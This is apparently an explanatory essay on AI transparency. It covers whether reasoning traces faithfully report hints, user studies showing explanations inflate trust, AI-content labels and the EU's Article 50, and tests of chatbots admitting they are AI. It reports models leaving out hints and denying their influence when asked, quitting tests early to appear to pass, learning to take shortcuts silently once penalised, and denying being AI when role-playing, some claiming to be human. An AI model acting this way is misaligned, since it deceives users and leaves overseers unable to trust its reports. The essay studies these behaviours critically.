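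Young also searched for hint-related words in the final answers, which are all that many users read. These words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young believes the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that a short answer omits most of a long trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. A summary might reveal more than the answer and less than the trace, but Young did not test summaries.

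### Asking the chatbot afterwards

A user who can't see the trace might ask for it. According to Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT-5 to take me behind the scenes of its brain*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually refuse and offer general information about how they work. But they do answer ordinary questions such as "Why did you recommend this one?" Claude's description of carrying the 1 was an answer to such a question.

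Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared what models wrote while answering with what they wrote when questioned later. Mehta ran 9,154 trials on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. The models were told to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions, most of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In the 1,908 trials with no further instructions, only 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of cases, the model said it had noticed one. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

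The gap between these figures is less serious than it looks because Mehta, unlike Young, counted every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. One question asked what GDP stands for and included a tag that marked a wrong option as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and explained why without mentioning the tag. Mehta counted this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, although the explanation omitted nothing that had affected the answer.

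In the 3,819 of Mehta's trials where nobody had told the model to look for hints, it chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 382 times (10%). This figure is more useful, but it may still overstate the problem, because Mehta did not check what the models would have answered without the hint, and they may have made some of the same mistakes anyway.

The 99.4% is also weak evidence that the models had noticed the hints, because the question suggested that there were hints. In a separate check, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported finding some in 68.2% of 220 trials.

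The follow-up answers may have made matters worse. Mehta classifies 317 of the 382 silent cases as denials in the follow-up, although almost every model said it had noticed a hint. Presumably most of these models admitted seeing the hint but denied that it influenced them. If those denials were wrong, a user who asked would have received a second false account.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When instructed to report every hint, they always did so in the main experiment. But Mehta found in a further experiment that this instruction lowered the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suspects that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. A user who demands an account of every influence might therefore get a worse answer.

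### Whether readers can follow a trace

Even a complete reasoning trace would be of limited use if readers misunderstood how its sentences influenced one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

The researchers took reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for easy school math problems. To test whether one sentence in a trace had influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Participants saw the trace with four earlier sentences marked and had to pick the only one that had influenced the later sentence. As a clue, they also saw how the later sentence would have begun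 without that influence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The model's reasoning later includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Asked which earlier sentence led to it, most readers would probably pick the one that restates the problem, including the 60 meters. The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have begun the later sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

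The 80 participants, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 such questions each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Participants did no better if they spent longer on a question, used AI more often, or had a background in science or engineering. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so they were probably not just guessing. They seem to have followed an idea of how the text worked that was wrong for Qwen3.

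This is good evidence that people cannot tell from reading a trace how the model used it. The participants had an incentive to do well, were given a clue and had to find only one influence. Less educated readers probably would not do better, since education made no difference among those tested.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that traces give lay readers false beliefs about the answer. The sentence that restates James's problem may have failed the test because the model could still read the 60 meters in the question. A reader who picks that sentence is wrong about what would happen if it were removed, but she may still understand the solution. The models solved every problem, and the experiment measured changes to a single sentence, not to the answer. It also required participants to make a judgment they might never make outside the study. Levy and colleagues used only simple math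 and two models, and participants read raw traces instead of the summaries most products show.

### What an unfaithful trace is still good for

A trace can be useful even if it leaves things out or does not match the model's computation exactly. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a trace can still be highly informative for monitoring a model if its contents correlate with the behavior being monitored. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a monitor checked whether an AI was quitting software tests early so that it would appear to pass. The monitor caught 60% of these cases when given only the AI's actions and 95% when also given the trace.

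This works best when the model needs the trace to do the task. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deleted parts of traces or inserted mistakes. The models' accuracy fell sharply on difficult questions but hardly changed on easy ones, even when the whole trace was deleted. A model that cheats on a long programming job may have to plan the cheating in writing, but it can answer a simple question without using its trace. Many of the questions lay users ask are probably closer to the simple kind.

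Developers also have to avoid training the model to write acceptable traces. When a small training run at Google penalized a model for shortcuts that it described openly, its use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Models may also learn to control what they write without such a penalty. In 2026 OpenAI found that its models were still poor at shaping their traces, but warned that this alone does not guarantee that traces remain useful. Later that year, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Better models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training give them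 more control over what they write.

Finally, a trace's usefulness depends on what the reader is looking for. A monitor looks for signs of wrongdoing, and one sentence about skipping the tests is enough to raise the alarm. Traces also seem to reveal wrongdoing better than they reveal ordinary influences. In Young's study, acknowledgments of the stolen answer key were more than twice as common as acknowledgments of the model's supposed earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

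A lay user more often wants to know whether an answer is sound, and a trace with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that. She also usually sees only a summary of the trace, which may omit the sentence that would have alerted her. The summary can still help her catch some mistakes. If she asks for hotels in Paris and it mentions Texas, she can correct the chatbot at once, even if the rest of the summary has little to do with how the chatbot chose the hotels.

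## Felt understanding: feeling informed without being informed

The people in Levy and colleagues' experiment could not tell which sentence of a reasoning trace had influenced another, but many may have felt they followed the trace. Felt understanding, or how well users think they understand something, can rise while their test score stays the same or falls. Psychologists knew of several causes of this gap before chatbots began to display their reasoning.

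### Why people feel they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, flush toilets and other devices, write out how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People believed they understood things in far more depth than they did, which Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. Xuan and colleagues think this illusion matters for AI because readers may assume an explanation covers more than it does. Writing out an explanation exposed the illusion in the study, but people who use AI products hardly ever have to do that.

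Reasons with no content can also satisfy people. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when the person claimed to be in a rush. But with twenty pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference, perhaps because people think harder about a request that will inconvenience them. Eiband and colleagues later tested software with "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that such explanations can influence users' trust.

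People also mistake ease for understanding. In a 2013 experiment by the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues, students watched a short video about why calico cats are nearly always female. Some saw a speaker who talked smoothly and looked at the camera, while others saw the same speaker read haltingly from notes. The first group expected to remember much more than the second, but both groups remembered about the same amount. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, and Fernandes and colleagues suspect that the models' reasoning affects readers in a similar way.

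### Ten logic problems and a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues tested how reasoning traces affect users by giving 559 people in the United States ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot on every problem before answering. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer, and a third watched the full reasoning trace appear and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

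The researchers chose problems so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Someone who copied every answer would therefore score five.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
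| Interest and excitement (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, because both used the same model, GPT-5. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it more interesting, but they didn't solve more problems. They also overestimated their scores by slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The full-trace group solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups and overestimated its score by significantly more than the answer-only group. It overestimated more because its members did worse without noticing. All three groups gave nearly the same estimates of their scores, and their confidence in individual answers did not differ significantly either. The paper nonetheless describes the result as traces inflating people's confidence in their own performance.

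The traces may not have caused the lower scores. GPT-5's full traces are not available to users, so the researchers gave this group a different model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Both models were right on half of the problems, but one may have given more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, since it gave people a chance to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. That is plausible, but the change of model could still explain the lower scores.

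Participants' comments suggest reasons for the scores. About 35% of the full-trace group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. One person "just followed exactly what it suggested". Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

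Participants judged their own performance poorly, even though the researchers promised a small bonus for estimating one's score exactly. In every group, people who had solved more problems gave barely higher estimates than people who had solved fewer. Those who said they monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more than the rest. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the overconfidence came from the chatbot.

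The study by Fernandes and colleagues also gives only weak support to the idea that easy reading caused the overconfidence. The evidence is a statistical link between overestimating one's score and enjoying the interaction, but the measure of enjoyment covered interest, excitement and novelty, not how easy the text was to read. Participants also rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores, so those who thought they had done well may have remembered the task more fondly as a result.

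*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 752 people played hiring managers and screened résumés with an AI that showed no reasoning, a little or a lot. Here too, people who saw the reasoning trusted the AI more, but they made less use of what only they knew.

### Bad reasons that persuade

The summaries in the LSAT experiment came from an AI's attempt to solve the problem, but Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, wrote explanations meant to mislead. They showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to choose one. An AI then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and participants chose again. The researchers had in mind a shop owner who pays for recommendations that bring drivers past the store.

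The AI justified its recommendations in four styles. One was a long, general discussion of topics such as topography and traffic signals. Another compared the recommended route only with routes that were even slower. These two styles changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. Flattery about the driver's "discerning taste" changed choices 18% of the time, and general formulas about distance and speed did so 15% of the time. A fifth version, which gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table by speed, still changed 10.7% of choices.

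The paper's headline figure is that 88% of participants changed their minds after "essentially meaningless explanations". This counts everyone who switched at least once across all the trials, so it overstates the effect of the explanations. At a switching rate of 10.7% per recommendation, someone who received twenty recommendations without any explanation would have about a 90% chance of switching at least once.

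The separate rates are more informative. Flattery and formulas did little better than no explanation, which suggests that people don't accept just any reason. The comparison with slower routes was true and relevant, so it wasn't really meaningless, but it left out the better routes. The table in the fifth version also made a slow recommendation easy to spot, which may partly explain that version's low rate.

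Even so, people often gave up the route they had first preferred, although the map showed the travel times. When Masters and colleagues asked which AI they would install in their own car, participants most often chose the two most misleading versions, the long-winded one (40%) and the one with the selective comparisons (38%). They might have been less satisfied with these versions if they had had to drive the longer route.

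An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings in photographs as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. A quarter of them worked alone. The others always received correct advice from a language model, either with no explanation, with a correct one, or with a wrong one that justified the named style by features of a different style. Afterwards everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

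| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 buildings | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Last 6 buildings, without AI | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for descriptions | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' data don't show, as they conclude, that wrong explanations made people worse at doing the task alone. On the last six buildings, people who had read wrong explanations did about as well as people who had read none. They did worse than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that they learned the wrong things about the styles. They described the styles significantly worse than people who had received only the AI's advice, though not significantly worse than people who had never had AI help.

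Participants could check the AI's writing against a correct description of each style at any time. Yet those with wrong explanations reported almost as much trust in the AI as those with correct ones (47% and 49% of the maximum) and slightly more than those with none (45%). These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that wrong explanations made people trust the AI less than no explanations did.

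People do notice some bad reasons. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a chatbot simple factual questions and decide whether to accept its answers. Asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the chatbot correctly answered no and gave either a sound or a flawed rationale. The flawed one placed Miami in California, then concluded that the city was not on the West Coast. Participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. One participant complained that the AI "kept making logical errors".

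Accepting an answer despite a flawed rationale was not necessarily a mistake, since the answer about Miami was right either way and most participants probably knew it already. Their response to statements of confidence is more worrying. The researchers ended some rationales, both sound and flawed, with a sentence about how sure the AI was, so these sentences did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. Participants, all of whom had university degrees, accepted 96% of answers when the sentence was confident, 84% when it was hesitant and 91% when there was none. The difference between a confident and a hesitant sentence was therefore 12 percentage points, compared with eight for an outright error in the reasoning.

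### What ratings miss

The simplest way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they understood it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, did this with 128 people and seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain AI models. Participants saw each chart on its own and with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. They rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 3.61 without the explanation and 3.96 with it, and trust in the model's predictions also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01.

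Participants may well have understood more. One chart highlighted parts of a circuit board, and the text explained that yellow areas had strongly influenced the model's classification of the board as defective, but that the colors did not show what the defect was. Someone who had never seen such a chart would probably learn something from this. But the text also mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. These figures are a reason to be impressed by the system, but they do not explain how the model works. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include such figures where available.

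Truss and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding, so the higher ratings could reflect learning, a good impression or both. Participants also rated the charts both with and without the text, so they could have guessed what result the researchers expected. The gain was largest among people with the least experience of such charts, who had the most to learn but were also least able to judge whether they had learned it.

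An ordinary comprehension test would help but could still miss errors. In the disease-risk experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people best understood a bar chart of each factor's importance and a plot of two measurements, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from these two kinds of explanation. The bar chart, for example, showed that a factor mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so readers could not validly infer from it that a higher body mass index would raise that risk.

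Participants also rated these two as easier to understand and more detailed than the other two kinds of explanation. These two explanations would therefore have ranked first on both a rating form and an ordinary test. Readers were drawing conclusions that the explanations did not support, but this showed up only on the questions whose right answer was "cannot infer".

Asking people how confident they were would not have caught these errors either. On questions that an explanation settled, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered incorrectly. But on the open questions, for two of the four kinds of explanation (the bar chart and the display of the whole model), people who wrongly believed that the explanation gave the answer were more confident than people who saw that it didn't. People who did well on the settled questions also did no better on the open ones.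 For the circuit board, a similar open question could be whether the board would pass inspection if someone replaced the highlighted part, since neither the chart nor the text settles that.

Users' preferences are also a poor guide to how chatbots should present their reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step traces were more helpful for checking the reasoning. With the formats they preferred, participants more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong. They also reported high trust in these formats but little willingness to verify them.

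The ratings in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* show a similar problem. Participants judged whether an AI's answers to hard math and science problems were right, and half of the answers were. When people felt that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they felt that it had not helped. But their judgments were correct less often when they felt helped (56% versus 67%). The feeling of being helped seems to have made people accept answers whether or not they were right, though some of the difference may have arisen because traces that led to wrong answers were harder to follow.

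### When explanations do help

Explanations sometimes raise understanding on tests as well. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions. People scored higher on understanding of the algorithm if they could interact with the explanation or see the algorithm's inner workings. Those who saw the inner workings understood more but did not feel that they did, possibly because there was too much to take in. Xuan and colleagues also cite a study by Bove and colleagues, in which showing several examples of changes that would alter a decision improved both tested understanding and satisfaction.

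The correct explanations in the architecture experiment may have taught people something too. Those who had read them classified 72.5% of the last buildings correctly on their own, compared with 65.4% for those who had received only advice. Spitzer and colleagues did not report whether this difference was significant.

These explanations were used for an easier task than the reasoning traces in the LSAT experiment. They were correct, and the tests covered what they taught, such as how an algorithm treats applicants or what an Art Deco building looks like. The LSAT participants had to decide whether the AI had solved a particular problem correctly, and half the time the trace or summary they saw led to a wrong answer. An explanation can teach people how something works without helping them catch the AI's mistakes.

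How often the AI is right also matters. In the architecture experiment it was always right, so people gained by trusting it, whatever their reasons. The same may be true of *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers judged how far to trust someone or something. The paper reports that a language model's explanations justifying its own verdicts raised the volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If those verdicts were mostly right, the volunteers could have improved just by adopting them. The sample was also tiny, and the people who built the system ran the test.

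The results for traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* are harder to dismiss, because the AI in that study was wrong half the time. The paper concludes that traces make people accept more answers, right or wrong, but its figures are more encouraging than that conclusion.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
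| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the traces appear to have helped. The argument written afterwards raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

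If the benefit is real, the participants' background may explain why it did not appear in the LSAT experiment. They were high school graduates who knew some math and science but mostly could not solve the problems, so they may have recognized sound steps they could not have found themselves. Among those who said they did not know how to solve a problem, 59% of judgments were correct with the trace and 47% without it. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 64% with the trace and 80% without it.

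## Implied meaning: AI labels, disclaimers, confidence and source links

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a sentence stating the chatbot's confidence affected people's decisions more than an error in its reasoning did. AI products surround their output with similar short cues, such as an "AI-generated" tag, a warning about mistakes or a link to a source. These cues are so short that little in them can be false or hard to read, but users have to infer most of their meaning and can infer wrongly even when the wording is accurate.

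An "AI-generated" tag on a picture of a flooded street means only that AI made the picture. A viewer may conclude that there was no flood, but a newspaper could have used an AI image to illustrate a real one. She may also conclude that the next photo in her feed is authentic because it has no tag, but a missing tag doesn't prove that.

### How people read "AI-generated"

People who see a headline labeled "AI-generated" tend to assume that AI did all the work. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes an experiment by Altay and colleagues that gave participants different definitions of the label. The weakest was that AI had only improved the text's clarity and style, and the strongest was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label made people skeptical only if they received the strongest definition or none at all. So if an editor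 used AI to tidy up a sentence and labeled the article "AI-generated", readers would probably be wrong about who wrote it.

However, readers don't take an "AI-generated" label to mean that a headline is false. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports that the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, but only about a third as much as a "False" label did.

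*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found a small effect. Its 3,861 participants came from a panel recruited through randomly chosen British addresses, so the result should describe the public better than a study of volunteers would. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

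The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by an average of 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about the same as if one reader in six had rated it a point lower and the rest had ignored the label. People who saw the label were also less interested in learning more about basic income, but they supported the policy as much as other readers did and were no more worried about online misinformation.

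Wang and colleagues told a random half of the participants beforehand that AI can write like a person and that news organizations increasingly use it. This weakened the label's effect, although they had expected the label to matter more to people who were thinking about AI. Perhaps people who had just read about AI-written news already suspected the unlabeled article. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If familiarity with AI weakens the label's effect, the effect may be smaller now.

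The label may do even less to protect people from persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told participants that the arguments came from either AI or a human expert. Most participants believed this, but the arguments persuaded them equally well in both cases. This suggests that labels may not make AI-written propaganda less persuasive, but also that they may not weaken accurate leaflets that a charity drafts with AI.

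A label's wording also affects what people infer from it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which people correctly understood "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" to mean that AI was involved, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. If a photographer used AI to brighten a picture, either of the last two labels could wrongly suggest an intent to deceive.

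A publisher could try to prevent wrong inferences by explaining exactly what the AI did. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested this with news articles. Its detailed disclosures said that a human editor had overseen the work and told readers how to report errors. Readers trusted these articles less than articles with no disclosure, and fewer of them subscribed. With a one-line disclosure, trust and subscriptions were about the same as with none. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI-generated content in social media feeds, participants still preferred the detailed version, and it led them to check sources more often.

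More checking and less automatic trust might be what a disclosure should achieve. But the publisher loses subscriptions as a result, while a competitor that discloses nothing avoids that loss. Disclosure also reduces trust outside journalism. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

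The meaning people take from a label also depends on the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Most social media feeds are mixed in this way, so a label there also affects how people see unlabeled posts.

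### How people read a missing label

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 images in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels half of them and no real images. Of the 850 unlabeled images, 150 are AI-made. An unlabeled image therefore has a 17.6% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% for a random image before labeling.

If a share *p* of all images is AI-made and a share *u* of those is unlabeled, the chance that an unlabeled image is AI-made is *pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*). The table shows this chance for different values of *u*.

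| Share of AI images without a label | Unlabeled AI images | All unlabeled images | Chance that an unlabeled image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (before labeling) | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| 90% | 270 | 970 | 27.8% |
| 50% | 150 | 850 | 17.6% |
| 10% | 30 | 730 | 4.1% |

A viewer is right to think that an image without an AI label is more likely to be real, but wrong to treat the missing label as proof. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of AI images the platform fails to label, which she has no way of knowing. If the platform misses 90% of them, a missing label is almost no evidence that an image is real.

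This calculation assumes that AI images go unlabeled at random, but people who want to deceive will try to avoid labels. Suppose that 20 of the 300 AI images are fakes meant to deceive, and that the platform labels none of them but labels 150 of the 280 harmless ones. Deceptive fakes would then make up 2.4% of the 850 unlabeled images, up from 2% of the whole feed before labeling. If the platform labeled all 280 harmless images, an unlabeled image would be much less likely to be AI-made than before labeling, but the chance that it was a deceptive fake would rise to 2.8%.

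People draw conclusions from missing labels. When only some news items carry a warning that they are disputed, people find the others more credible. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

The absence of an AI label is even weaker evidence that a claim is true than the absence of a warning on disputed news, because an AI label is only about how an image was made, not whether the claim it illustrates is true. For example, a real photo of a flood in another country would correctly carry no AI label even if its caption gave a false location.

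### Meta's label on real photographs

A platform can also wrongly label images as AI-generated. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on images whose files contained hidden markers that image software adds when someone uses an AI tool. Photographers soon found the label on their own pictures. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a photo he had posted of a basketball game and suspected that a cropping tool in Adobe's software had triggered it.

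Meta admitted that minor retouching could trigger the label. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for more information. That September, for images that AI had edited but not generated, it moved the label into a menu.

"Made with AI" was arguably correct, because AI had played some part in the picture, but a viewer would naturally conclude that the game had never taken place. The vaguer "AI info" avoids that implication, but a viewer can't tell from it whether AI invented the scene or removed a speck of dust. For edited images, viewers see the label only if they open a menu, so if someone uses AI to remove a person from a real photograph, many will assume that the photograph is unaltered.

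Even a low rate of such errors makes labels much less reliable, because real images usually outnumber AI images. Suppose the platform with 700 real and 300 AI images labels half of the AI images and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. Of its 185 labeled images, 35 (19%) are then real. YouTube's automatic labels, introduced in 2026, can catch AI videos that creators fail to declare, but if the software mislabels even a small share of real videos, many of its labels will be wrong.

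### What Article 50 requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people about several uses of AI. The table follows the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* and leaves out the duty for systems that recognize emotions or sort people by their biometric data.

| Duty | Who must fulfill it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
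| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | The provider of the chatbot or agent | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | The provider of the system that generates it | Standard editing. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 |
| Label deepfakes visibly | The organization or professional using the AI | Private use. Obvious art and satire need only an unobtrusive notice |
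| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The organization or professional using the AI | Text that a person has properly reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. The rules define a deepfake as an image, video or recording that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly, so the subject only has to be something that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented person can count, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.

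Each exception is sensible on its own, but together they leave a lot of AI content unlabeled. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician for fun and posts it online has no duty under Article 50 to label it, and neither does a platform that only hosts it. A newspaper may publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked its substance. Nobody has to label deepfakes from before August 2026. A European who has heard that the law now requires labels might therefore trust unlabeled content more than the law justifies.

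The guidelines are not binding, but they are fairly strict about wording. According to the European Commission, providers can't rely on the word "assistant" to tell people that a chatbot is AI, because the word is too ambiguous. They can't rely on "this system uses LLMs" either, since many people won't know what that means for them. A general notice that "Services on this website use AI" is also not enough, nor is a notice that appears only in the terms of use. Friedman, whose article on the guidelines appeared that August, observes that the sparkle symbols in many AI products don't always show which content is AI-generated.

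The guidelines call information clear if people can notice, access and understand it easily. A label can meet this definition and still lead readers to believe that AI wrote an entire article when it wrote only one paragraph. The EU's optional icons could help. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes a basic icon, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. In the Commission's tests with users, the basic icon performed better on every measure when it appeared with a word such as "modified". ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, also reports that people understood content better when the icon showed whether AI had created or modified it.

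That extra word is optional, however. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on labeling only have to show the letters "AI". According to the law firm Bird & Bird, cited by PPC Land, making the distinction compulsory might affect copyright, since "generated" can suggest that no human author exists. Companies would then have a financial reason to prefer "modified", and some might use it for content that AI had almost entirely created.

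Because the icons are optional, companies may also invent their own. *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* (Rudl, 2026) quotes Raphael Fischer, a researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund, who warns of a patchwork in which users have to learn a new system for every platform. Fischer considers labels a useful step, but says they can show only whether AI was involved, not whether the result is correct, fair or reliable.

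### Asking a chatbot whether it is one

The guidelines also require providers to design chatbots that disclose what they are when asked. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models do this. They asked six models 20 variants of questions such as "Are you a human?" and varied the developer's instructions, which a model receives before a conversation starts and users normally don't see.

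| Developer's instructions | How often the model said it was AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, except for one model |
| Be Jane, who is 20 years old | Under 50% of the time for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Less often still |
| Be Jane and never say that you are AI | Under 1.5% of the time for every model |

The exception in the first row was Hume's EVI model. When the researchers added an instruction to always disclose, models that were also told to hide their nature still disclosed it less than 25% of the time.

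For these figures, the researchers counted every unclear reply as a failure, including "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything", so not every failure was a claim to be human. But some replies were plainly false. One model described itself as a "completely human friend", and another as "just a regular guy".

Whether a lie of this kind deceives anyone depends on who wrote the instructions. A user who asked a model to play Jane knows that Jane is an AI, but a customer who reaches "Jane" through a shop's website may not. The shop might have chosen the name only to sound friendly, without realizing that a role can make the model less honest about being an AI. If the customer suspects that Jane is an AI and asks, a denial leaves her worse off than not asking, because she now has a direct answer and no obvious reason to doubt it.

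The results may no longer describe the leading chatbots, since the models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer ones have replaced, and the test came before Article 50 took effect. Gausen and colleagues also asked only one question per conversation, in English, and didn't test finished products, which may have extra safeguards. Their results do show that a model that discloses it is AI in ordinary use may not do so when playing a role. GPT-4o also disclosed that it was AI more consistently by voice than in text.

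### Warnings that are always there

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they are AI or can make mistakes. Gausen and colleagues reproduce examples from Claude and Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and note that the print is small. They suggest the small print may be deliberate, because a discreet notice technically satisfies a transparency rule without spoiling the experience. They also cite research showing that people stop noticing warnings they see often.

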